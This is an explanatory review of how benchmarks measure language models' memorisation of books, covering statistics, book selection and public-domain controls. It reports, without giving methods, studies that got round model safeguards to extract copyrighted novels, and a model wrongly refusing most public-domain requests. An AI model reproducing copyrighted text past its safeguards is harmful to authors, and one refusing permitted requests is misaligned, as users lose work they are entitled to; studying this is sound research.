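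Measuring how likely a model is to reproduce each passage almost word for word is hard because a 50-token target, with a vocabulary of 32,000, has more than a trillion variants that differ from it in at most two tokens. Researchers could let the model write many continuations and count the close ones, but near the 0.1% threshold a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 attempts per passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* describes a faster method that keeps only the 20 likeliest partial continuations at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the finished ones that are close enough. This takes about as much computation as 20 attempts, and the total is a lower bound on the true probability. On passages from Wikipedia, the share that OLMo 2 32B could reproduce rose from 1.42% with exact matching to 2.57% when near matches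 also count.

### Plots, characters and questions

Copyright can also cover a novel's plot and characters, and none of the units above would detect a retelling in new words. *COPYBENCH* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2024) tests for copied wording as well as copied plot and characters.

Chen and colleagues test literal copying with 758 passages from 16 copyrighted novels. The model receives 200 words and continues the text, and software compares its continuation with the next 50 words of the book. The score depends on the longest series of words that both texts share in the same order, even with other words in between. If the model also writes 50 words and 40 of them match, the score is 0.8. The benchmark reports the share of continuations that score above 0.8, so a copy with a few changed words can still count. Chen and colleagues report this share instead of an average score because most continuations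 were nothing like the book and a few were almost identical to it.

The test of plots and characters covers 118 novels that have a study guide on CliffsNotes. GPT-4 listed about 20 important events from each guide's summary. The model under test receives the beginning of a story, based on one of these events, and has to continue it as an original story. A second model checks which of the listed events appear in the story. A story counts as copying events if it contains more than five of them, and as copying characters if it contains more than three of their names, not counting any in the prompt.

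The two tests can give opposite results. Among 2024 models, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo copied less text than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.4% of continuations, down from 2.0%) but more plots (3.4% of stories, up from 1.5%). Chen and colleagues also tried a filter that stops a model from completing any run of words found in the books. For Llama 3 70B, it cut literal copying from 10.5% to 0.6%, while event copying went from 6.9% to 7.2%. The filter would therefore have looked almost completely successful on a benchmark that tested only exact passages.

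The event scores are less certain than the literal ones. When people checked a sample of stories, only 68% of the events the software had reported were in them, compared with 93% of the character names. A model can also know a famous plot from summaries and film reviews, so retelling it does not show that the model has memorised the novel's text.

Some test items are questions about a book's content. CopyBench has 589 of these on 16 books, with answers of two or three words. It counts a correct answer in the model's favour, since copyright doesn't protect facts. Tests of unlearning may count it against the model. According to *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026), the benchmark MUSE tests models on the *Harry Potter* novels with both verbatim passages and questions, and uses the questions to check whether knowledge of the books is gone. CleanSlate, an unlearning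 benchmark from *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (2026), has 12,088 questions on books and songs.

### Why a sentence count overstates the evidence

If a benchmark's 4,000 sentences come from 40 novels, they provide far fewer than 4,000 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that has memorised one page of a novel has probably memorised others.

Suppose a benchmark has B books with M sentences from each. The scores vary by a total variance σ². A share r of this variance comes from differences between books, and the rest comes from differences between sentences in the same book. This share is the within-book correlation. It is 0 if sentences from the same book are no more alike than any others, and 1 if all the sentences from a book get the same score. Averaging over more sentences reduces only the variance within books, so the average score of one book has the variance:

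σ² × (r + (1 − r)/M)

The average over all B books has this variance divided by B. For n independent sentences, the variance of the average would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size, the number of independent sentences that would be just as informative:

n = BM / (1 + (M − 1)r)

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of correction to the survey statistician Leslie Kish in 1965 and applies it to texts written by the same person, a case much like sentences from one novel. The table shows the result for two benchmarks with 4,000 sentences each.

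| Within-book correlation r | 40 books, 100 sentences each | 200 books, 20 sentences each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 367 | 1,379 |
| 0.3 | 130 | 597 |
| 0.6 | 66 | 323 |

If r is 0.3, the sample from the 40 books is equivalent to about 130 independent sentences, and the sample from the 200 books to about 597. If a model reproduces 10% of the sentences, treating all 4,000 as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 0.9 percentage points. The correct margin is 5.2 points for the 40 books and 2.4 for the 200.

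Adding sentences from the same books barely increases the effective sample size, which stays below B/r however large M becomes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) derives this ceiling for repeated ratings of the same item. For 40 books and r = 0.3, the ceiling is 133. Going from 100 to 1,000 sentences per book adds 36,000 sentences but raises the effective sample size only from 130 to 133.

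The value of 0.3 is only an illustration, and the real value depends on both the model and the books. If a model had memorised some books in full and none of the others, r would be 1, and one sentence per book would be enough. If it had memorised the same small share of every book, r would be 0. If it could reproduce 90% of the sentences in one book and 1% in each of nine others, r would be about 0.8, so 0.3 could well be too low for models that have memorised a few books almost completely.

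Published results show large differences between books. *OWL* (2025), which tests whether models recognise passages from novels in several languages, reports high accuracy for *Alice in Wonderland* and *Of Mice and Men* and close to zero for less famous works. Outside literature, *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) measured the correlation between questions from the same source in a benchmark on industrial maintenance, where each rule produces about 45 questions. The correlation was around 0.9 for all 30 models, so more than 5,000 questions gave only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Once this was accounted for, the difference between the top two models was no longer statistically significant.

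Clustering can also make a pattern look much stronger than it is. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* tested whether a model predicts a sentence more easily if its corpus contains more copies, using 747 sentences and models from two families. Among sentences from the same novel, the correlation was only about −0.08, where −1 would be perfect. Across whole novels it was −0.94, but that figure rests on just six data points, one per novel, and the paper suggests that it mostly reflects which authors' prose each model family predicts more easily.

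Using several prompts for the same passage also inflates the number of test items. CopyBench lists 2,274 prompts, but these are three wordings for each of 758 passages from 16 books. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) warns about the same practice in safety tests, where many prompts come from a few templates.

Researchers can account for the grouping in the margin of error by using the clustered standard error, a formula given in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). It uses the actual scores, so it doesn't need a guess for r. It is less reliable for small benchmarks, and a benchmark of 16 or 40 novels is small however many sentences it contains. In the simulations of *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), only a Bayesian model that explicitly included the groups gave accurate margins at every sample size.

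### How large the collections are

The next table applies the same invented value, r = 0.3, to all the main collections, so its last column is useful only for rough comparison.

| Collection | Books | Items per book | Tokens | Effective size if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues, random passages (one run) | 4,000 | 10 passages | 4 million | 10,800 |
| Xu and colleagues, full set | 500 | about 6,900 chunks | not reported | 1,667 |
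| Cooper and colleagues, sliding window | 200 | one passage every 10 characters | not reported | 667 |
| Chen and colleagues, plots and characters | 118 | 5 story openings | not reported | 268 |
| Xu and colleagues, random subset | 50 | about 9,500 chunks | not reported | 167 |
| Chen and colleagues, literal copying | 16 | about 47 passages | not reported | 51 |
| Chen and colleagues, questions | 16 | about 37 questions | not reported | 50 |
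| *Memorization* | 32 | 1 score for the whole book | not reported | 32 |
| *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* | 6 | about 125 sentences | not reported | 20 |
| Mueller and colleagues | 40 | not reported | 4.9 million | unknown |
| CleanSlate | 50, plus songs | 12,088 questions in total | not reported | unknown |
| MUSE | *Harry Potter* novels | not reported | not reported | unknown |

The ranking by effective size depends largely on the number of books. CopyBench has fewer story openings (590) than literal passages (758), but the openings have about five times the effective size because they come from 118 novels. The 3.46 million chunks used by Xu and colleagues have a smaller effective size than a single run of 40,000 random passages from Books3. Effective size reflects only precision, so a large one does not correct for a biased choice of books, and Cooper and colleagues picked half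 of their 200 books by hand.

### Many books or whole books

Measuring books in full takes a lot of computing time. Cooper and colleagues' sliding-window tests of 200 books on 14 models took 394 GPU days (days of work for one of the processors that run the models), or a little over three hours per book and model. Their random samples took between 8 and 45 minutes per model on four GPUs, or three GPU hours at most. They could therefore test ten passages from each of 4,000 books in about the GPU time needed to measure one book in full. Counting near matches would take roughly 20 times as long per passage, so testing the same 200 books on 14 models would keep one GPU busy for more than 21 years.

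Measuring a whole book is worth the money when the question is about that book alone, as in a lawsuit over a particular novel. Cooper and colleagues (2026) call this a census, because it tests every passage and leaves no sampling error. But a census of one novel has an effective sample size of about one for estimating how much a model has memorised of novels in general.

For that question, books are usually harder to get than computing time. Chen and colleagues explain the small size of CopyBench by the difficulty of obtaining the full texts of copyrighted books and by their wish not to publish many excerpts. If adding a book costs k times as much as scoring one more passage, the number of passages per book that gives the most precise average for a fixed budget is:

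M = √(k × (1 − r)/r)

If obtaining and cleaning a novel costs as much as scoring 1,000 passages (k = 1,000), and r is 0.3, the best number is about 48 passages per book. If r is 0.8, it falls to 16. A team that already has the books, as with Books3, has a much lower k and should take only a few passages from each.

Researchers can also combine the two approaches by testing a few passages from many books and then running the sliding window on the books from which a model reproduces anything. Ten passages per book are enough to find the most heavily memorised books. If a model can reproduce half of a book's passages, the chance that it reproduces none of the ten is about one in 1,000. But if it has memorised only a single chapter of each book, or about 5% of the text, researchers would overlook 60% of the books. Testing 50 passages per book would reduce that to 8%, but the first round would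 take five times as much computation.

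## How far do results from famous novels apply to other books?

Most book benchmarks consist largely of famous novels. Their results apply to books in general only if models have memorised little-known books about as much, but studies that tested both have found very large differences.

### Early results from GPT-4

In 2023, *Speak, Memory* used a test called name cloze to compare several kinds of fiction. The researchers took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, hid the name and asked the model to fill it in. GPT-4 correctly answered "Okonkwo" for a passage from Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* in which a man and his family take baskets of seed-yams to their farm. A book's score is the share of correct answers over 100 passages. Guessing rarely works, since answering "Mary", the most common name, every time would score 0.6%. One of the researchers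 tried the test without looking anything up and scored zero.

The study covered 571 works of fiction and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then ran ChatGPT.

| Source | GPT-4 (2023) | ChatGPT (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| Novels from before 1923 | 24.4% | 7.2% |
| Science fiction and fantasy | 23.5% | 10.8% |
| Horror | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| Bestsellers | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Action and spy novels | 3.2% | 0.7% |
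| Mystery and crime | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Romance | 2.9% | 1.1% |
| Pulitzer nominees | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| English-language fiction from outside the US and UK | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Novels by Black authors | 1.7% | 1.1% |

GPT-4 found the right name about 14 times as often in the old classics as in the novels by Black authors. It scored barely higher on bestsellers than on Pulitzer nominees, so high sales alone made little difference. Within each group, a few books stood out. GPT-4 scored 98% on *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, 76% on the first *Harry Potter* novel and 57% on *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

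The choice of books also affects how much two models appear to differ. GPT-4 scored 17 percentage points higher than ChatGPT on the old classics but only 0.6 points higher on the novels by Black authors.

But a model can do well at name cloze without having memorised the exact text. It might recognise *Things Fall Apart* from the yams and machetes and supply the hero's name. *OWL* (2025) tested models on passages from 20 English-language books, including machine translations into six languages, among them Yoruba and Tahitian, in which none of the books had been published. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, filled in 6.3% of the names in these translations, although it could not have seen those sentences in training. *OWL* also points out that names such as Alice come up so often in the *Speak, Memory* passages that high scores are easier to get. Both problems favour famous books, so name cloze probably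 exaggerates how much more text a model has memorised from them than from other books.

### Chosen and random books

Cooper and colleagues tested for exact text instead. They used their sliding window to test 14 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 200 books from Books3. The models, all from 2023 and 2024, were nine versions of Meta's Llama plus Pythia 12B, DeepSeek V1 67B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Gemma 2 27B and Phi 4.

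The researchers drew 100 of the books at random and chose the other 100 themselves. They started with *The Great Gatsby* and books by the authors suing Meta, then added popular novels, academic books they liked and some public-domain works. After noticing that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised certain very popular books, they added more bestsellers. Because early results influenced the selection, the average for the hand-picked half describes only those 100 titles.

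The results below are averages of the per-book coverage that Cooper and colleagues published for Llama 3.1 70B (2024), the model that had memorised the most.

| Coverage by Llama 3.1 70B | 100 chosen books | 100 random books |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 19.6% | 1.7% |
| Median | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| Books below 2% | 37 | 89 |
| Books above 10% | 39 | 2 |
| Books above 50% | 15 | 0 |

Seven of the chosen books are in the public domain in the United States. The mean for the other chosen books is 15.2%, still about nine times the mean for the random half.

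Famous novels account for much of the average coverage even in the random half. It happens to include Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, with 49%, and Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, with 30%. The other 98 books average 0.9%, and some of that is text the author didn't write. For most of the 200 books, the researchers could extract little beyond the copyright notice. Quotations can also raise coverage. *Embraced*, a book of Christian devotions in the chosen half, has between 2.9% and 7.0% coverage on all 14 models, whatever their size, probably because it quotes the Bible.

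Memorisation also increased more over time in the chosen half than in the random half. From Llama 1 65B (2023) to Llama 3.1 70B (2024), mean coverage rose from 7.6% to 19.6% for the chosen books and from 0.8% to 1.7% for the random ones. *The Alchemist* and *Slaughterhouse-Five* account for two thirds of the increase among the random books.

A result for one book doesn't carry over to other models either:

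| Book | Llama 1 65B (2023) | Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) | Gemma 2 27B (2024) | Phi 4 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 34.8% | 96.3% | 58.2% | 21.5% | 1.7% |
| *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | 67.3% | 81.2% | 30.6% | 19.2% | 5.1% |
| *The Alchemist* | 11.9% | 49.1% | 5.8% | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| *Beloved* | 1.9% | 12.5% | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| *Gone Girl* | 0.8% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
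| *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Llama 3.1 70B has only 81% coverage of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* because the Books3 file is an annotated edition with a foreword and an appendix that the model has not memorised. The same model generated a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of the *Harry Potter* novel when given its opening words.

### Why a model memorises some books and not others

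The best-supported explanation is that a model sees some texts many more times than others during training. A little-known novel may be in the corpus once, as a file in Books3, while a famous one may also be there as pirated copies, other editions, excerpts and quotations. *Speak, Memory* estimated the number of copies by taking a ten-word string from each of ten passages per book and counting exact matches online. Google returned an average of 3,074 results for the first *Harry Potter* novel, 92 for *The Hunger Games* and 41 for *A Game of Thrones*.

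Books with more matches online tended to score higher in GPT-4's name cloze test. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings are identical, was 0.74 for books published before 1928 and 0.37 for later books, which have fewer copies online. *Speak, Memory* suggests that popularity explains both the number of copies and the memorisation.

*Memorization* (2025) measured a book's popularity by its number of ratings on Goodreads. The researchers gave 500 tokens from a book to a chat version of Llama 3.1 70B whose safeguards they had weakened, then compared the next 30 tokens it wrote with the real text. They repeated this throughout 32 Project Gutenberg books. The correlation between a book's number of ratings and its median Jaccard overlap with the model's text was 0.5. *The Communist Manifesto* had the highest overlap, at 0.95, followed by *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* at 0.91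 and *Romeo and Juliet* at 0.76.

A correlation of 0.5 means that ratings account for about a quarter of the variation in scores between books. With only 32 books, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.7. Gutenberg added five of the books after the training cutoff, and four of those have few or no ratings. The model was almost certainly not trained on these five, so their low scores strengthen the correlation without showing that popularity matters among books it was trained on.

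Models do not always reproduce popular books more than obscure ones. *The First Book of Adam and Eve*, an old religious text, had only 344 ratings, yet the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B reproduced it fairly well, with a median overlap above 0.4, probably because many religious websites carry the text. In the 200-book study, the huge bestsellers *Gone Girl*, *The Girl with the Dragon Tattoo* and *The Goldfinch* have between 1% and 2% coverage on the same model. The number of Google results is not a reliable predictor of coverage either. *A Game of Thrones* had fewer than half as many results as *The Hunger Games* but has 39% coverage, against 14%.

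The number of copies cannot be the whole explanation, because models trained on the same book memorise very different amounts of it. Llama 3.1 8B has only 2.6% coverage of the *Harry Potter* novel that the 70B version has memorised almost completely. Larger models generally memorise more, and so do later versions of Llama, although Meta trained all of them on Books3. Cooper and colleagues write that the reasons are not fully understood.

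Results can vary widely even for the same writer. Ta-Nehisi Coates is one of the authors who sued Meta. Llama 3.1 70B has 14.3% coverage of his essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power*, 0.9% of his novel *The Water Dancer* and none of his memoir *The Beautiful Struggle*. Cooper and colleagues conclude that class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of many, are a poor fit for claims about memorisation.

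### Newer models

The models in these studies are now old. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models from 2025: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They had to bypass safeguards on Claude and GPT-4.1. At best, they recovered 95.8% of the first *Harry Potter* novel in long, nearly exact stretches from Claude, 76.8% from Gemini, 70.3% from Grok and 4.0% from GPT-4.1.

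The study tested eleven books in copyright, mostly ones that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised. Most attempts still recovered 10% of the book or less, but Claude produced nearly all of two books in copyright and two in the public domain. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter of *Harry Potter*, so a low result does not prove that a model had memorised little. The study shows that commercial models from 2025 had memorised some famous novels almost whole, but it gives no estimate for ordinary books.

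*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a 2026 paper, reported higher coverage, up to 85–90% for books, on altered versions of GPT-4o (2024), Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 (both 2025). It tested 243 combinations of book and model. Cooper, who co-wrote the studies of 200 books and of commercial models, disputes the figure, which would otherwise suggest that newer models have memorised far more books than earlier tests found. The paper counts any match of five consecutive words, while the usual minimum is about 37. It also combines matches from 100 outputs for each excerpt, so the outputs total roughly 100 times the length of the book. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six places count as covered.

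Cooper accepts that the longest matches in the paper, which run to hundreds of words, are real. But the paper has no negative controls, so readers can't tell how much of the 85–90% comes from common phrases or from wording that the prompts revealed. The figure can't be compared with the coverage in the 200-book study. None of these papers tested a model released in 2026.

### From a sample to all books

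An invented example shows how much the choice of books can distort an average. Suppose a model has memorised 20% of the text of every famous book and 1% of every obscure one. If famous books make up 90% of a benchmark, the average is:

0.90 × 20% + 0.10 × 1% = 18.1%

If only 1% of all books are famous, the true average is:

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.19%

The benchmark overstates the average by a factor of about 15, even though every measurement in it is correct. The 200-book study also overstates the average, but by less. Its overall mean for Llama 3.1 70B is 10.7%, more than six times the mean of its random half.

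Weighting each group by its share of all books, as in a stratified sample, gives the correct 1.19%, but the result then depends heavily on the obscure books. In a benchmark of 100 books, only ten are obscure, and they receive 99% of the weight. If coverage among obscure books has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, the standard error of their average is 3/√10, or about 0.95 points, which is almost as large as the average. With 50 obscure books, it would be 0.42 points. A benchmark with no obscure books can't be corrected.

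The right weights also depend on the question. Counting every title equally suits someone who wants to know what has happened to a typical author's book. A publisher worried about lost sales might weight books by copies sold. If the famous 1% of titles made up half of all sales, the sales-weighted average would be 10.5%.

The random half of the 200-book study also has limits. It was drawn from Books3, which is only a selection of published books and is not restricted to novels. The sample includes *All the Onions*, *British Destroyers* and several cookery books.

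### Which writers are missing

Women wrote 11 (28%) of the 40 books that Mueller and colleagues tested. We can't tell whether this is low without knowing women's share of all the books that could have been chosen, which nobody has counted for most periods. Victorian Britain is an exception, because *Common Library 1.0* reports estimates for the roughly 25,000 novels published in the British Isles between 1837 and 1901, and for the 204 still in print in series such as Penguin Classics.

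| Victorian novels | By women | By men | Author's gender unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All novels (estimate) | 42% | 47% | 10% |
| Still in print in classics series | 24% | 76% | 0% |
| Common Library | 39% | 55% | 7% |

Women's share of the reprinted classics is little more than half their share of all the novels. A benchmark that takes its Victorian novels from a list of classics is likely to have the same bias, even if its builders pay no attention to gender.

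The Common Library shows how to match a sample to a population. Its builders selected 75 novels as follows:

1. They divided the population into groups by year of publication and author's gender. For example, women published 288 novels in 1894, or 1.1% of the total.
2. They drew a group at random, giving each a chance equal to its share of the population.
3. They drew a novel from that group at random, using a bibliography of 15,322 titles.
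4. If no library had put scans of the first edition online, they drew again.
5. They picked one chapter at random and typed it out by hand.

This matches the population only in the two characteristics used to form the groups. Novels in several volumes make up 57% of the Common Library but only about 29% of all Victorian novels, partly because the bibliography over-represents them. The builders do not call their collection representative in the statistical sense. It also contains single chapters, which are enough to test random passages but not to measure coverage of whole books. Building a similar collection of modern novels would first require an estimate of how many were published each year and by whom. For a memorisation benchmark, it would make sense to group books by the number of copies online as well, which is more closely related to memorisation than the author's gender is.

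Many benchmarks contain few translated books, and Mueller and colleagues deliberately excluded translations. The random half of the 200-book study includes *The Alchemist*, translated from Portuguese, and six translations from Arabic, French, Hindi, Polish and Spanish. Llama 3.1 70B has 49% coverage of *The Alchemist* and between 0% and 1.6% of each of the other six, so an average over the seven would be a poor guide to translated literature.

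Results in English may not apply to other languages either. In *OWL*, models correctly identified the title and author of 64% of English passages on average, but only 47% of passages from published Spanish, Turkish and Vietnamese translations. The study could include only books that had been translated into all three languages, which favours international successes.

Adding more non-Western and minority writing would probably lower a benchmark's average score, judging by the results in *Speak, Memory*. But a model can still reproduce text from individual books in a group with a low average. Llama 3.1 70B has 32% coverage of *Things Fall Apart*, a Nigerian novel that schools in many countries teach.

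### The case for famous titles

Famous books are a good choice for finding the worst cases, because heavy memorisation is so rare that a random sample can easily miss it. None of the 100 random books in the 200-book study has more than 50% coverage on Llama 3.1 70B, while 15 of the chosen ones do. Zero in 100 is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of almost 3%. At that rate, about 5,800 books in Books3 would have more than 50% coverage.

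A single book can also matter a great deal in court, since US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each infringed work.

In such a search, researchers can only find memorised books among those they think to test. Cooper and colleagues chose many of theirs for their popularity, so they could have overlooked texts like *The First Book of Adam and Eve*, which many websites copy although few people rate it. The highest coverage they found is therefore a lower bound on the worst case. Searching the web or a public training corpus for strings from many books, as *Speak, Memory* did, would give a better list of candidates than fame alone.

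## Why are public-domain books used as controls?

A chatbot that reproduces none of the copyrighted novels in a benchmark may have been trained by its developer to refuse such requests, or it may be unable to recite any book. To distinguish these cases, Mueller and colleagues also asked for text from public-domain books, which anyone may copy. If a model recites *Moby-Dick* at length but produces nothing from *The Hobbit*, it can recite books, so the missing text from *The Hobbit* must have another explanation.

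### The four possible results

| Copyrighted text | Public-domain text | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Much | Much | The model has memorised both kinds of book, and no safeguard effectively holds them back. |
| Little | Much | The model can recite books. Either a safeguard withholds the copyrighted ones or the model has memorised less of them. |
| Little | Little | The model cannot recite books, a safeguard blocks all of them, or the prompts do not work. |
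| Much | Little | The training data contained few old books, a safeguard blocks the wrong ones, or the test uses different editions from those in the training data. |

### Seven chat models in 2024

Mueller and colleagues tested seven chat models in the latest versions available on 15 January 2024, so their results are now history. Three were OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 70B. Researchers had built two others, Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 13B, from Meta's Llama models, and the last two, Luminous and OpenGPT-X, came from Europe. The test used the 20 copyrighted and 20 public-domain books described earlier and ran as follows:

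1. The researchers wrote 29 templates for requests and filled them in for each book, which gave 1,147 prompts. Most resemble what a student might ask for, such as the first chapter or a famous passage. They designed some of the others to get round the models' safeguards.
2. They put the prompts to each model 30 times (25 for OpenGPT-X), because a chatbot's answers vary.
3. Software searched each answer for text from the book. A match could differ from the book in single words if the two words before each difference agreed. This allowed for British and American spellings, and it found 52.5% more matches than an exact comparison.
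4. They counted only matches longer than 160 characters, and ignored text that merely repeated the prompt.
5. For each group, they added up the lengths of the matches and divided the total by the number of books.

The 160-character limit comes from a German law on websites where users post content. Under certain conditions, the law presumes that excerpts up to this length are lawful. In this collection, 160 characters are about 36 tokens, fewer than the usual 50. But earlier research on newspaper articles found no chance matches longer than about 100 characters, so longer matches are probably memorised text.

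The result is a number of characters per book. It is not coverage, because overlapping matches from different prompts can each count towards the total. Mueller and colleagues then compared the two groups with what they call the copyright discrimination ratio:

ratio = (characters per copyrighted book) / (characters per public-domain book)

They also labelled a random sample of at least 260 answers per model and group by hand to measure how often each model refused. The refusal figures below include empty answers and refusals for any reason.

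| Model | Characters per copyrighted book | Characters per public-domain book | Ratio | Refused, copyrighted | Refused, public domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 774.5 | 33,034.1 | 0.023 | 73.6% | 19.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.5 | 2,716.0 | 0.023 | 96.0% | 91.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 697.2 | 1,898.7 | 0.367 | 44.1% | 11.5% |
| Vicuna 13B | 521.7 | 3,446.8 | 0.151 | 0% | 0% |
| Luminous | 6.2 | 217.8 | 0.028 | 35.7% | 32.8% |
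| Alpaca 7B | 3.6 | 158.5 | 0.022 | 0% | 0% |
| OpenGPT-X | 0.3 | 0.0 | undefined | 4.4% | 4.5% |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 show why the control is useful:

GPT-4: 774.5 / 33,034.1 = 0.023

Llama 2: 697.2 / 1,898.7 = 0.367

Without the public-domain books, GPT-4 would look slightly worse than Llama 2, because it reproduced 11% more text from the copyrighted books. It reproduced about 17 times as much as Llama 2 from the public-domain books. For every character of copyrighted text, GPT-4 produced 43 characters of public-domain text, while Llama 2 produced fewer than three. GPT-4 could evidently recite a great deal, and it refused requests for copyrighted books almost four times as often as requests for public-domain ones.

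A low ratio does little to reassure a publisher, though, because a model can lower it by reciting more public-domain books. Between June and November 2023, GPT-4's ratio fell from 0.143 to 0.023. Its copyrighted total fell by 77%, but its public-domain total also rose by 42%, without which the ratio would have been 0.033. Anyone using the ratio therefore also needs to look at the copyrighted total.

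### The same ratio for different reasons

Alpaca has almost the same ratio as GPT-4, although it refused no requests in the labelled sample. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this small model had memorised little except very popular public-domain texts. They think a large difference in ratio between two models of similar capacity suggests that at least one developer treated the two kinds of book differently, but they do not treat every ratio below 1 as a sign of safeguards. Comparing models can also mislead, since Llama 2 refused 44% of requests for copyrighted text and still had a higher ratio than Vicuna, which refused none.

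Alpaca's ratio also depends on very little text. Its 3.6 characters per copyrighted book come to 72 characters over 20 books, less than half the length of the shortest match that counts. Most runs must therefore have found no match, and the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is 0 to 0.133. The intervals for GPT-4 (0.016 to 0.040) and Llama 2 (0.295 to 0.452) are far apart. All these intervals reflect only how much the answers to the same prompts vary, not how the ratios would change with a different set of books.

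GPT-3.5 Turbo matches GPT-4's ratio for a different reason. It refused nearly every request, including 91% of those for public-domain text, so its ratio comes from the few it answered. It wrongly cited copyright in 34.8% of its responses about public-domain books and refused for another reason, or without giving one, in 56.3%.

Earlier versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo could recite public-domain books. In June 2023, the model reproduced 25,390 characters per public-domain book, slightly more than GPT-4 did at the time. By November, its public-domain total had fallen by 89% and its copyrighted total by 98%. The ratio of copyrighted to public-domain text improved from 0.114 to 0.023, but users also lost access to most of the public-domain text.

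### Books the model has almost certainly seen

Popular public-domain novels also make good positive controls. Developers have no copyright reason to leave them out, and a large training corpus probably contains several copies of each. If a test finds no memorised text in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, it is probably too weak to find any in a newer novel. The same books can serve as retain sets in unlearning tests.

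In *RECAP*, Duarte, Li and colleagues (2025) used public-domain books in EchoTrace, a benchmark of 35 complete books in three groups and 20 research papers. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 with a method that got round the models' safeguards.

| Group | Books | Examples | Average score | 40-token passages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public domain | 15 | *Frankenstein*, *Treasure Island* | 0.621 | Hundreds or thousands from most books |
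| Copyrighted bestsellers | 15 | *The Hobbit*, *Twilight* | 0.460 | Very uneven, up to about 3,000 from one book |
| Published in 2025, after training | 5 | *Atmosphere*, *Deep End* | Not reported here | At most one per book and model |

The score is ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1. Like CopyBench's test of literal copying, it allows other words between the shared ones. A close paraphrase can score above 0, so 0.46 does not mean that a model recited 46% of a book. The count of passages is stricter because it allows at most five wrong tokens out of 40.

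Duarte and colleagues attribute the gap between the first two groups to training data, because public-domain books are widely available and free to use. This is plausible because their method overcame more than three quarters of the refusals on every model, which should have largely closed the gap if safeguards alone had caused it.

Their results also show how a public-domain control can fail. When they simply gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the start of a passage and asked it to continue, it scored 0.051 on public-domain books and 0.008 on copyrighted ones. But it had refused 96.2% of these requests, so the low scores did not show that it was unable to recite books. With the full method, it scored 0.819 on public-domain books, the highest of the four models, and 0.624 on copyrighted ones. A researcher who finds little text from either group should therefore count refusals before concluding that the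 model has memorised little.

Most developers do not publish their training data, so researchers usually have to assume that it includes a given public-domain book. To check this assumption, Duarte and colleagues repeated the test on OLMo 2 32B, whose developer documents its data sources. They reasoned that the training data must include all 15 public-domain books because it draws on Project Gutenberg, but they did not search for each passage. The model reproduced a lot of text from these books and from several copyrighted bestsellers, but none from the five new books.

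*Hubble* (2025) trained a family of models for studying memorisation and inserted short passages from Gutenberg books into the training data. The passages come from both popular and unpopular books, judged by download counts, so that others can study how the amount of related text in the training data affects memorisation.

A good positive control should be popular as well as out of copyright. Duarte and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on five Gutenberg books with fewer than 500 downloads a month, compared with more than 250,000 for *Frankenstein*. They recovered far fewer passages from these five than from the famous books. The model may never have seen the five books, or may have seen them too rarely to memorise them, so if a test fails on a book like this, nobody can tell whether the test is at fault.

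### Do safeguards follow legal status?

A safeguard against copyright infringement should block requests for the text of copyrighted books but allow requests for public-domain ones. If a benchmark contained only copyrighted books, a model could get a perfect score by refusing every request for a book, even one from a teacher who wants the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* (1859).

*SHIELD* tests for both kinds of mistake. It uses 100 books that are in the public domain in most countries, 50 that are in copyright in most countries and 20 whose status is mixed. The researchers kept the first 1,000 words of each book. They asked the models for the first 100 words in one prompt and gave them the first 50 words to continue in another. They counted an answer as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I apologize" or if the provider's filter had blocked it. The table averages the results of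 both prompts for five models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Refused, copyrighted | Refused, mixed status | Refused, public domain | Longest copied run, copyrighted | Longest copied run, public domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 75% | 70% | 75% | 2.7 words | 3.4 words |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 40% | 2% | 5.4 words | 58.5 words |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0% | 0% | 17% | 6.6 words | 10.6 words |
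| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 0% | 4% | 7.8 words | 19.7 words |
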